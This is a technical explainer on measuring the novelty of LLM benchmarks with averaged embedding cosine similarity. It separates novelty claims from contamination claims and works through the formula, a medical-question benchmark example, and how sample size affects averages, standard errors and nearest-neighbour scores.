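# Measuring How New an LLM Benchmark Is: Averaged Embedding Similarity to Public Datasets and What It Says About Contamination

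## What does a benchmark builder want to show by comparing datasets?

Builders of new language model benchmarks report averaged embedding similarity to show that their questions differ from those already in circulation. They turn every question into a vector, measure how closely each of their vectors aligns with each vector from a public dataset, and take the mean. *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (Hosseini, Sin and colleagues, 2024) uses it to measure the novelty of its consumer health questions. Some builders also read a low number as a sign that no model was trained on the questions, which is a separate claim that needs different evidence.

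### Why training on the test spoils the score

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for such models, with a way of grading the answers. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls the whole set an "evaluation" and a single question a "test item", and notes that others say "benchmark".

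A model's score on a thousand benchmark questions matters mainly as an estimate of how well it will answer the far larger number of similar questions that users will ask. Once the model has trained on those thousand, its score is a poor guide to how it will do on the rest. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who saw nothing.

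OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or word-for-word details of the problem. Google's model did so given only a task's ID number.

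This kind of knowledge can let a model pass a task it would otherwise fail. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release history that such a parameter existed. An equally skilled programmer who had never seen the project's later versions could have written a sensible fix and still failed the tests. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

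### Copies and rewordings

This problem is usually called contamination. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding et al., 2024) defines it as any leakage of the evaluation data into the training data, and separates leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question with its answer. This definition doesn't specify what counts as the same question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) distinguishes exact duplicates from semantic duplicates. An exact duplicate is a training text that contains the test question verbatim, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is a training text that is worded differently, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. This report uses "contamination" for both.

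An invented medical question shows the difference:

- Original: "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache if I am already taking warfarin?"
- Exact duplicate, from a web page of patient questions: "**Q12.** Can I take ibuprofen for a headache if I am already taking warfarin?"
- Semantic duplicate, from a forum: "My doctor has me on warfarin. Is it safe to use ibuprofen when my head hurts?"

Taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the risk of bleeding. A model that has learned to answer the forum post can also answer the original.

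A reworded test question counts as a leak because training on it can raise a model's score nearly as much as training on the original. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had an LLM reword the test questions from GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems, then trained Llama 2 13B, an open model, on the rewordings. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, compared with 100% after training on the originals themselves. The model had far more exposure to the test questions than it would get by accident from the web, so the size of the jump doesn't show how much leaked questions would raise scores in ordinary training.

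### Matching word sequences

The oldest way to look for leaks is to search for strings that the test questions share with the training data. A developer flags a question if it shares a long enough n-gram, or run of n consecutive words, with that data. Some developers count characters or tokens (the word fragments that models process) instead of words. Developers have not agreed on how long the run should be. According to Ravaut and colleagues, OpenAI used 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, while Meta used 10 tokens for Llama 2 and 8 for Llama 3.

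The original warfarin question is exactly 13 words long, so it contains a single 13-gram. The web page contains the same 13-gram, so the search finds it. The forum post shares only the words "ibuprofen" and "warfarin" with the original, and no two consecutive words, so the search would miss it even if it looked for runs of just two words.

Developers can also grade the overlap instead of giving a yes or no. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a paper on searching very large text collections, cuts each test question into overlapping 50-character strings, with a new one starting at every word, and computes the share that occur in the corpus. It labels the question clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. The warfarin question yields four strings. If the web page were in the corpus, all four would match and the question would count as dirty. If only the forum post were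 there, none would match and the question would count as clean, even though its equivalent was in the training data.

Real cases are similar. At the start of one GSM8k problem, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day", which Yang and colleagues reworded as "produce 16 eggs each day". They made similar small changes throughout the rest of the problem, so a search for shared 10-grams does not match the two versions.

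Spiesberger and colleagues tested how well standard filters catch semantic duplicates. They searched for duplicates of programming problems in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data, and ran the filters over the pairs they had confirmed. GPT-3's 13-gram rule caught 6.09% of the pairs for CodeForces, a collection of competition problems, and 0.10% for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single filter caught more than 6.52% on either. The test somewhat disadvantages string matching, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data and because the pairs include training problems that are more general than the test problem, as well as plain paraphrases. Even so, a developer who relies on n-grams alone will miss most leaks of this kind.

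String matching also produces false positives. Yang and colleagues describe two multiple-choice questions in group theory, a branch of algebra, that ask about different statements but match because they have the same four answer options.

### From text to vectors

Builders turned to embeddings so that they could recognize similar texts even when the wording differs. An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, called the text's embedding. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. *Mobile-MMLU* (2025), a benchmark of everyday questions for models on phones, used an encoder that represents each question by 768 numbers, and removed questions that were too close to one another.

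The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors **a** and **b** it is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

where d is the number of components and ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**, the square root of the sum of its squared components. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

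A two-dimensional example with made-up numbers shows how the formula works. Suppose an encoder gives the original warfarin question the vector (3, 4) and the forum post the vector (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If "How long does a sprained ankle take to heal?" has the vector (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so its similarity to the original question is 0. The lengths of the vectors don't affect the result. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as (3, 4), but their similarity is exactly 1. Builders hope for the pattern in this example, where a rewording that shares no two consecutive words with the original scores nearly as high as a copy would.

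An n-gram either occurs in a text or does not, but cosine similarity is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a threshold. Yang and colleagues point out that a high threshold misses rewordings and a low one flags uncontaminated questions. For example, replacing "warfarin" with "paracetamol" in a question would keep its subject and almost all its words but change the answer. An encoder may well place the two versions close together.

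Many developers therefore use both tools and add a further check. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact models, used a 5-gram search on the pretraining text and an embedding search on the fine-tuning instructions. It counted a training text as contaminated only if the text matched a benchmark question in both meaning and what it tested.

### Three collections, two claims

Each of these tools compares two collections of text, and the meaning of a result depends on which two are compared. Three collections matter here. The benchmark is the new set of questions, and its builder has all of it. The reference datasets are public datasets that the builder chooses for comparison. The training corpus is the text used to train a particular model. Its developer usually keeps it private, in which case outsiders can only study how the model behaves, as Ravaut and colleagues explain.

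The training corpus is also far larger than any reference dataset. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text, which included all the data from the later training phases but only 1% of the text from the main phase. Training corpora and reference datasets overlap because public datasets are on the web and developers train on web text. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets after release, which makes it hard for developers to keep them out of new corpora.

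A builder who compares a benchmark with public reference datasets can make a novelty claim, which is that the benchmark's questions differ from those in the datasets. The contamination claim is that a given model has not trained on the questions or their equivalents. This claim is about the benchmark and the model's training corpus, not the reference datasets.

Published work contains both claims. *League of LLMs* (2025), in which models write test questions for one another, compared its mathematics questions with 9,322 from three public sets. It found an average 5-gram overlap of 5.11% and an embedding similarity of 0.4856, and concluded that the questions were not simple paraphrases of existing ones, which is only a claim of novelty.

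*Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares datasets for a different reason. Models trained on one dataset made large gains on the paper's benchmark, and the comparison was meant to rule out that the training data had revealed the answers. The paper reports no identical questions and a cosine similarity of 24.1% between the training questions and the benchmark questions, and argues that contamination does not explain the gains. Whether 24.1% is low enough is open to dispute, but the paper at least compares the right collections, because the training data was available.

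It is easy to confuse novelty with freedom from contamination. *InfoSynth* (2026), which presents a method for generating benchmarks, defines novelty as a statistical distance between the embeddings of a new dataset and those of existing ones, and describes it as serving the broader goal of "contamination-free" benchmarks. The distance is evidence about novelty, but using it as evidence about contamination requires assuming that the existing datasets resemble the models' training data.

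Either claim can be true when the other is false. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly competition for strong school students, and its organisers vet the problems for originality. Someone who compared the 2025 exam with the usual public mathematics datasets could fairly have called it new. Yet *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 of the exam's 30 problems were already online in similar form: six on the question-and-answer site Mathematics Stack Exchange, one on Quora and one on a tutoring site. Training corpora commonly include forum pages like these, but a comparison with other benchmarks would miss them. The paper adds that most of the eight problems were easy and did not change the overall results. Its findings show that similar problems were available for training, but not that any model had trained on them. The evidence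 is stronger for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks came from public code repositories rather than earlier question sets. OpenAI's probing showed that models had learned some of those tasks in training.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), by contrast, built GSM1k to resemble a public dataset as closely as possible. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they tested whether models had memorised GSM8k by commissioning 1,205 new problems like it. Human writers worked from GSM8k examples, without help from any LLM. When other people tried to pick out the new problem from a set with four GSM8k problems, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. GSM1k as a collection therefore hardly differs from GSM8k, and a builder could not honestly present it as a departure from public datasets. But the individual problems were new and Zhang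 and colleagues kept them private, so the models they tested had almost certainly not trained on them. Some of those models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, a gap that would have been harder to interpret if the two benchmarks had been less similar.

The contamination claim here depends on the problems having been kept secret, not on a similarity score. In a new testing programme, the US standards institute NIST also tests models on data it keeps sequestered, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). The GSM1k problems are no longer secret, because Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face now offers them for download. Their similarity to GSM8k has not changed, but anyone who says that a newer model has not trained on them needs new evidence.

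## How is the averaged similarity score computed?

One example of this calculation comes from the consumer health benchmark that Hosseini and colleagues presented as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. Most of their work came before the comparison, because they had to make a set of separate medical questions from a log of what people had typed into a chatbot.

### From chat log to questions

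The chatbot is Lavita Medical AI Assist, run by the company where several of the researchers work. Hosseini and colleagues took everything that users entered between its launch on 31 October 2023 and 12 February 2024. The log held 1,693 conversations, of which 1,011 had a single turn. They treated each input as a question in its own right, even when it continued a conversation, and then reduced the collection in four steps:

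| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| All user inputs | 4,271 |
| After removing duplicates, the site's own sample questions and non-English text | 2,698 |
| After GPT-4 had picked out the medical questions and corrected their language | 1,446 |
| After a person had checked GPT-4's choices | 1,298 |
| After clustering by similarity | 1,077 |

The site shows visitors a few sample questions from a pool of trending ones. The researchers dropped any user query that was just one of these questions.

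GPT-4 was then given a single prompt to decide whether each input contained a direct medical or health question and to correct spelling and grammar without changing the meaning. To check the classification, two people labelled a random sample of 337 inputs. They agreed on 94% of them, and GPT-4 gave the same answer on 91% of those. Many of the disagreements concerned questions that were unclear without the rest of the conversation, such as "What dose of spermidine did they use?" To check the corrections, the researchers compared each corrected query with its original using a string-matching tool and set a threshold of 85% similarity. One annotator then read all 1,446 remaining questions and removed 148.

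### Removing near-duplicates

Some of the 1,298 questions could still be rewordings of others, so Hosseini and colleagues embedded them all with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large encoder, set to produce 1,024 numbers per question. They then computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of questions.

They gave these distances to DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together, and set its maximum distance between neighbours to 0.25, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.75. In the made-up example with the blood thinner warfarin, the original question and the forum post had a similarity of 0.96, so their distance is 0.04 and they would count as neighbours. The question about a sprained ankle is at a distance of 1 from the original and 0.72 from the forum post, so it would be a neighbour of neither. DBSCAN also links questions through intermediate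 ones. If A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can end up in one cluster even if A and C are more than 0.25 apart.

The researchers chose the threshold by trying several values and reading the resulting clusters, looking for groups that were neither too specific nor too broad. They settled on 0.75, which produced 1,077 clusters, and kept the medoid of each, the question with the smallest total distance to the others in its cluster. This removed 221 of the 1,298 questions, or 17%. Splitting 1,298 questions into 1,077 clusters leaves at least 856 clusters with a single question, so most questions had no near-duplicate.

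This step treats each pair separately, so a single pair at 0.80 could remove a question from the benchmark, however dissimilar the other pairs were. For the comparison with other datasets, Hosseini and colleagues used the same encoder and cosine similarity but reported only the average.

### The comparison with three public datasets

The reference datasets are three well-known collections of consumer health questions. MedRedQA has about 51,000 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, each with an expert's answer. HealthSearchQA, from the Med-PaLM project on medical language models, has 3,375 health questions that people commonly enter into search engines. MASH-QA has more than 34,000 question-answer pairs from the health website WebMD.

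Hosseini and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,077 questions from each of these datasets, the size of their benchmark, so every comparison uses the same number of questions. The samples cover about 2% of MedRedQA, 3% of MASH-QA and 32% of HealthSearchQA. They embedded only the questions, not the answers, again at 1,024 dimensions.

The score for two datasets is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of questions, with one question from each dataset. Each dataset has 1,077 questions, so each score averages 1,077 × 1,077 = 1,159,929 similarities. Four datasets can be paired in six ways, so the full analysis produces six scores from nearly 7 million similarities. Three scores compare the benchmark with a reference dataset, and the other three compare the reference datasets with one another.

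Hosseini and colleagues conclude from the scores that their benchmark overlaps little with the existing datasets, and they offer this as a measure of how new their questions are. They show the scores only in a diagram and don't explain in the text how low a score has to be to count as low. Their released code includes a notebook for the similarity analysis, so a reader with access to OpenAI's encoder can redo the calculation, although a new random draw would give slightly different scores.

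The paper doesn't claim that the tested models had never seen the new questions, and it doesn't present the similarity scores as evidence of that. Its introduction mentions the concern that well-known benchmarks may have leaked into training data as one reason new benchmarks are needed.

### The formula

Suppose the benchmark B has n questions with embeddings **b**₁, …, **b**ₙ, and the sample R from a reference dataset has m questions with embeddings **r**₁, …, **r**ₘ. The averaged similarity is

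S(B, R) = (1 / nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(**b**ᵢ, **r**ⱼ)

where i runs from 1 to n and j runs from 1 to m. The two sums add up the similarities of all pairs, and nm is the number of pairs. Hosseini and colleagues describe this calculation in words. Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, a paper on making language models safer, print the same double sum in different notation. Every pair has equal weight, so in the medical case each one contributes less than a millionth of its own similarity to the score.

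The formula has a much shorter equivalent. Suppose that every embedding has length 1. If an encoder's vectors don't, dividing each by its length fixes this and leaves all the cosine similarities unchanged. The bottom of the cosine fraction is then 1 × 1, so the similarity of two questions is just their dot product, the sum of the products of matching components:

S(B, R) = (1 / nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ **b**ᵢ · **r**ⱼ

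Now take a single benchmark question **b**ᵢ. Adding up its dot products with all the reference questions gives the same result as adding up the reference vectors first and taking one dot product at the end:

**b**ᵢ · **r**₁ + … + **b**ᵢ · **r**ₘ = **b**ᵢ · (**r**₁ + … + **r**ₘ)

The same rule applies when we add up over the benchmark questions. The double sum therefore becomes one dot product between two totals, and dividing the first total by n and the second by m turns them into means:

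S(B, R) = (1 / nm) (**b**₁ + … + **b**ₙ) · (**r**₁ + … + **r**ₘ) = **u** · **v**

The average similarity over all pairs equals the dot product of **u**, the mean of the benchmark's vectors, and **v**, the mean of the reference vectors.

### Two questions against two

A small case makes this easy to check. The benchmark consists of the original warfarin question and the ankle question, with the earlier made-up vectors scaled to length 1. The reference sample consists of the forum post about warfarin and a new question, "Should I put ice on a twisted knee?", with the vector (1, 0). The four similarities are:

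| | Forum post (0.8, 0.6) | Knee question (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin question (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Ankle question (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | 0.80 |

They add up to 2.64, and dividing by 4 gives an averaged similarity of 0.66.

If we average the vectors first, the benchmark's mean is (0.7, 0.1) and the reference sample's is (0.9, 0.3). Their dot product is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, the same number.

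The second route needs far less arithmetic. In the medical case, working through all the pairs takes about 1.2 billion multiplications per score, while using the mean vectors takes 1,024 once the averaging is done. An ordinary computer can handle either, so the saving hardly matters at this size. More importantly, the score depends only on the two means, so replacing every question in the reference sample would not change it if the new questions had the same mean vector.

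The dot product of the means is easy to confuse with their cosine similarity. In the example, **u** has a length of about 0.71 and **v** about 0.95. Both are shorter than 1 because the question embeddings in each set point in different directions and partly cancel out when averaged. The cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, which gives 0.98. Reporting that figure instead of the average over pairs, 0.66, would make the two sets look almost identical.

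The three quantities are linked:

**u** · **v** = ‖**u**‖ × ‖**v**‖ × cos(**u**, **v**)

The averaged similarity can therefore be low because the two datasets cover different topics, so their mean embeddings point in different directions. It can also be low because the questions within one or both datasets vary so much that the mean embeddings are short, even if the datasets cover mostly the same topics.

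### The same average in other papers

Diao and colleagues applied the score to prompts for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find out what harmful output it can be made to produce. They trained one model to write attack prompts and another to resist them, in three rounds. To check that the attacks stayed diverse, they compared the prompts from each round with their own training set and with HH-RLHF, a public collection of attacks written by people.

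Their paper describes the calculation in two conflicting ways. The appendix gives the double sum, while the main text describes averaging each prompt's highest similarity to any prompt in the other dataset. In the example above, the two benchmark questions have best matches of 0.96 and 0.80, so the main text's method would give 0.88 instead of 0.66.

The published scores fit the double sum. Diao and colleagues report 0.4052 for their training set compared with itself and 0.6099 for HH-RLHF compared with itself. If they had averaged each prompt's highest similarity instead, both scores would have been 1, because each prompt's best match in its own dataset is itself. The score between the two datasets is also 0.3699 in both directions. The double sum guarantees this symmetry, whereas an average of best matches usually depends on which dataset one starts from.

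A dataset scores only 0.41 or 0.61 against itself because the average includes every prompt's similarity to all the others, and in a large dataset these pairs vastly outnumber the identical ones. No fixed value of the averaged similarity therefore shows that two datasets are the same. Compared with an exact copy of itself, the two-question benchmark has two pairs at 1 and two at 0, which average to 0.5. That is lower than its score of 0.66 against the reference sample, which contains neither of its questions. Similarly, Diao and colleagues report that BeaverTails, another public safety dataset, scores 0.6135 against HH-RLHF, slightly more than HH-RLHF scores against itself.

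The scores also depend on which dataset a builder picks for comparison. From the first version of the attacking model to the last, the similarity of its prompts to the training set fell from 0.4116 to 0.3457, while their similarity to HH-RLHF rose from 0.3770 to 0.4521. Diao and colleagues call the scores relatively low and infer that the generated prompts are highly diverse. That inference is weak, because a thousand near-identical prompts could also score low against both datasets. Comparing the generated prompts with one another tests diversity more directly, and they did this in a separate experiment on the effect of the starting prompts. By this measure, the pooled output of several rounds was slightly less varied than output from the first version alone, scoring 0.4676 against itself compared with 0.4194.

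In a more recent paper, *Little Brains, Big Feats*, Baturova, Bruches and colleagues (2026) report much lower similarities. They tested how well small language models answer Russian questions when given documents to draw on, using a benchmark of 100 random examples from each of four public datasets and one private one. The cosine similarities between these five sources ranged from 0.06 to 0.12, which they took as a sign of broad topic coverage and varied wording.

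Like Hosseini and colleagues, Baturova and colleagues take equal random samples and report a single figure for each pair of datasets. If each figure is an average over all pairs of sampled items, it summarises 100 × 100 = 10,000 similarities. But Baturova and colleagues don't state that they averaged over pairs, give a formula, name an encoder, or specify whether they compared the questions, the answers or the accompanying documents. They also use the figures differently, because all five datasets are parts of the benchmark. Low similarity between them is therefore evidence that the benchmark is varied, but doesn't show whether it differs from datasets outside it.

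Without these details, nobody can tell whether scores of 0.06 to 0.12 are lower than the 0.35 to 0.61 in *SEAS* because the material is more varied, or only because the encoder or averaging method is different.

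## Why are the random samples matched in size?

Hosseini and colleagues cut all three reference datasets to 1,077 questions but don't explain why. They probably wanted a fair comparison, since MedRedQA has about 15 times as many questions as HealthSearchQA. With more questions to compare, a larger dataset raises the similarity of the closest match to the benchmark and the number of near-identical pairs, but not the average similarity.

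### The average is the same at any sample size

The averaged similarity equals **u** · **v**, the dot product of the benchmark's mean vector and the reference sample's mean vector. In any single random sample, **v** will differ a little from the mean vector of the whole reference dataset, **v**_D. Over all possible samples of a given size, these differences cancel out, so the expected score is

E[S(B, R)] = **u** · E[**v**] = **u** · **v**_D

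The sample size m doesn't appear in the result.

The two-by-two example from the previous section shows the same thing. Suppose the forum post about warfarin and the question about a twisted knee make up the entire reference dataset, so the full score is 0.66. A sample of one question contains either the forum post, which has an average similarity of (0.96 + 0.28)/2 = 0.62 to the benchmark, or the knee question, which has (0.60 + 0.80)/2 = 0.70. Each is equally likely, so the expected score is (0.62 + 0.70)/2 = 0.66, the same as the full score.

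Matching the sizes therefore removes no bias, because the average over a random sample is unbiased whatever the sample's size. But the first 1,077 posts in a forum archive are not a random sample. They could all come from one flu season, and cutting every dataset to the same length would not correct for that.

Dataset size changes the average in one case, when a builder compares a dataset with itself and includes each question's similarity of 1 to itself, as Diao and colleagues appear to have done for their safety prompts. These self-pairs make up 1/n of all pairs in a dataset of n questions. If different questions have an average similarity of 0.30, a dataset of 10 questions scores 0.37 against itself, while one of 1,000 scores 0.3007. Within-dataset similarity avoids this problem by leaving out the self-pairs. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025), a statistics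 paper, proves that the expected value of this kind of average is the same at every sample size.

### A million pairs from a thousand questions

Sample size does affect how far a single draw is likely to fall from the expected score. The 1,159,929 similarities behind each of the medical scores are not independent measurements, because each reference question appears in 1,077 of them. If the sample happens to include a vague question such as "Is this normal?", which an encoder might place fairly close to almost any health question, that one question raises 1,077 similarities at once.

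In *Identities, Not Pairs*, Khazem (2026) measured the effect of treating overlapping pairs as independent. The paper covers systems that decide whether two images show the same thing, such as a product or a landmark, by checking whether their embedding similarity exceeds a threshold. Developers often set the threshold using all the pairs they can form from a set of labelled images. Khazem tested a confidence bound that assumes these pairs are independent and is supposed to hold 95% of the time. In the worst case, it failed in 55% of draws. Although Khazem was estimating how often similarities exceed a threshold rather than their average, the pairs overlap in the same way.

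To get the right standard error, group the pairs by reference question. Let qⱼ be the average similarity of reference question j to all the benchmark questions. The score is simply the mean of q₁, …, qₘ, so the sample provides m observations, not nm. If these averages have a standard deviation of s and the whole reference dataset has M questions, then

standard error ≈ (s / √m) × √(1 − m/M)

The second factor accounts for samples that cover much of the dataset. It falls to zero when the sample is the whole dataset, because no random variation remains.

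Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 for the individual similarities and 0.05 for the averages qⱼ. Both figures are made up, but a builder can calculate the real ones from the embeddings. For MedRedQA, the standard error is 0.05/√1,077 times the second factor, 0.99, or about 0.0015. A score of 0.30 would usually be within 0.003 of the score for the full dataset. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.10/√1,159,929, or about 0.00009, which is 16 times too small.

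Even the correct standard error is so small that a new random sample would rarely change the second decimal place by more than one. Matching the sample sizes makes the three comparisons similarly but not equally precise. HealthSearchQA's sample covers about a third of the dataset, which lowers its standard error to about 0.0013 if s is the same.

This calculation treats the benchmark as fixed. Hosseini and colleagues describe theirs as part of a growing collection. A builder who wants the score to hold for future questions from similar users also has to account for the chance variation in which questions have been collected so far. If the benchmark questions' averages also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the combined standard error is √(0.05²/1,077 + 0.05²/1,077), or about 0.0022. A larger reference sample would reduce only one of the two terms.

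Sampling error matters more in small samples. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a method for generating questions that require both research and calculation, compares the variety of its questions with that of three other benchmarks. It uses 198 questions from each because the smallest, GPQA Diamond, has 198. It measures variety as the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between pairs of questions within a benchmark, calculated with three encoders. *DRBENCHER* scores highest with all three, but its lead over the runner-up ranges from 0.019 (0.248 against 0.229) to 0.050 (0.548 against 0.498).

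For pairs within one sample, the standard error is about 2s/√n, with a factor of 2 because replacing a question changes both sides of the comparison. If s is again 0.05, each benchmark's average would have a standard error of about 0.007, and the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.010. The smallest lead would then be only about twice its standard error. Using all 500 problems in MATH-500, one of the other benchmarks, would have made its average more precise without biasing it.

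*DRBENCHER* has a better reason to use equal samples for its other measure, Self-BLEU, which scores each question by the word sequences it shares with any of the others. In a larger sample, a given sequence is more likely to appear in at least one other question.

### The closest match gets closer

Nearest-neighbour similarity depends on the number of reference questions in the same way. For each benchmark question, a builder keeps only the similarity to the closest reference question. Adding reference questions can raise this number but never lower it, because the previous closest match is still available.

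A normal approximation gives an idea of how much it rises. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025), a paper on fast vector search, argues that the cosine similarities between one text and all the texts in a dataset roughly follow a normal distribution when the embeddings have many dimensions. For n independent draws from a normal distribution, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a simple formula for the expected largest value. It lies about

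(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations above the mean. This comes to 3.26 for 1,077 candidates and 4.24 for 51,000.

Suppose one benchmark question's similarities to the questions in MedRedQA have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected similarity of its closest match is 0.30 + 3.26 × 0.10 ≈ 0.63 in the size-matched sample and 0.72 in the full dataset. The table covers other sample sizes and includes the standard error of the average from the previous example.

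| Reference questions | Expected average | Standard error of the average | Expected closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.0050 | 0.55 |
| 1,077 | 0.30 | 0.0015 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.0004 | 0.69 |
| 51,000 (all) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.72 |

The difference between 0.63 and 0.72 comes entirely from the number of candidates, and it could easily change how a builder reads the result. Hosseini and colleagues treated a similarity of 0.75 as close enough to group questions within their own benchmark. Under the normal approximation, the chance that a given pair reaches 0.75 is about 3.4 in a million. If all 1,077 benchmark questions had the same mean and standard deviation, about 4 would have a match at 0.75 or above in the size-matched sample, and about 170 would have one in the full dataset.

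These numbers are only illustrative, because the normal approximation is least reliable at the extremes, where the closest matches are. Real health questions also cluster by topic. A forum may have only a few dozen questions about warfarin, but they will be much closer to another warfarin question than a normal curve predicts.

The effect seems to appear in real data. In *ZeroShotDataAug*, Ubani, Polat and Nielsen (2023) asked ChatGPT to write new examples for three text classification tasks and were concerned that it might have memorised the public datasets for those tasks. For each generated example, they found the highest similarity to any example in the training set, and separately in the test set, then averaged these maximums.

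| Dataset | Closest match in training set | Closest match in test set |
|---|---|---|
| SNIPS (requests to a digital assistant) | 0.629 | 0.553 |
| TREC (factual questions) | 0.634 | 0.528 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.635 | 0.600 |

The generated text was closer to the training set in all three cases, and two word-based measures showed the same pattern. Ubani and colleagues attribute this to the training sets' larger size, since more examples make a close match more likely. A reader who overlooked the size difference could take the result as a sign that ChatGPT had memorised the training sets in particular.

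This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by cutting the training sets to the size of the test sets. Another possible cause is that Ubani and colleagues wrote their prompts after looking at five training examples per class, which may have pulled the generated text towards the training data. If the gap had disappeared with size-matched samples, that would have been good evidence that size was responsible.

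### Counting near-duplicates

The number of similar pairs also grows with the size of the dataset. A dataset of n questions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling its size roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could exceed a similarity threshold. The share of questions with at least one near-duplicate rises too. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, about 5% of questions would have a near-duplicate in a dataset of 520, and about 41% would in a dataset of 5,200, even though the questions are no more repetitive.

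In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) controlled for dataset size when they measured repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse them. They counted a request as unique if its similarity to every other request in the same dataset was below a threshold, which they varied from 0.7 to 0.99. No standard value exists for how much repetition is normal, so they used the arithmetic problems in GSM8k as a baseline, cutting GSM8k to the size of each safety dataset.

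At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the problems in the matched GSM8k sample. In HarmBench, 16% had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% in its matched sample. Because each dataset was the same size as its matched sample, the gaps can't be due to one having more chances to produce a match. With all of GSM8k, more of its problems would have had near-duplicates, and the safety datasets would have looked less unusual than they are.

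### One text for a whole benchmark

*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) makes the most elaborate use of size matching. It examines how far existing benchmarks test the same abilities, at a time when submissions to the NeurIPS benchmark track had risen from 252 in 2021 to 1,820 in 2024. The study compares 89 benchmarks in three ways, using results from 32 models. Most of the 89 are parts of two collections, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, so the set is less varied than 89 unrelated benchmarks would be.

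Wu and colleagues matched the sample sizes because they thought differences in size could bias the similarity score. Their first comparison used embeddings. For each pair of benchmarks, they randomly drew as many questions from each as the smaller one contains. They joined the questions from each benchmark into a single text, used an encoder called MPNet to turn each text into one embedding, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two. They averaged the similarity over 1,000 random draws.

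That concern is reasonable for a score that represents each benchmark by a single vector. Suppose the vector behaves like the mean of the question embeddings. The mean of a small sample includes a lot of chance variation, so the means of two small samples point in more different directions than the means of the full datasets. If W is the within-dataset similarity, the expected squared length of the mean of n embeddings is W + (1 − W)/n. The last term is the chance variation, and it shrinks as n grows. With W at 0.30, the means of two random samples of 10 questions from the same large dataset would have a cosine similarity of about 0.81. For samples of 1,077 questions, it would be about 0.998. The average over pairs doesn't have this bias because it doesn't divide by the lengths of the means.

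However, the appendix shows that the procedure cuts each joined text to the encoder's maximum length. Wu and colleagues name MPNet but not the exact version. The standard MPNet sentence encoder has a limit of 384 tokens, as Tom Aarsen of Sentence Transformers, which publishes it, confirmed in reply to paulmoonraker's Hugging Face post *max model size / max seq length*. With that limit, a benchmark with 100 questions of 20 words each would produce a 2,000-word text, and the encoder would process only the first 15 questions or so. Matching two benchmarks at 100 questions or at 1,000 would then make little difference, since the encoder would discard most of the text in either case.

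The main text describes random draws from both benchmarks, but the algorithm in the appendix resamples only the larger one. It embeds the smaller benchmark once, in its original order. If Wu and colleagues ran the algorithm as printed, they used the same few opening questions from the smaller benchmark in all 1,000 draws. Averaging over the draws would then reduce the effect of chance in the choice of questions from the larger benchmark, but not from the smaller one.

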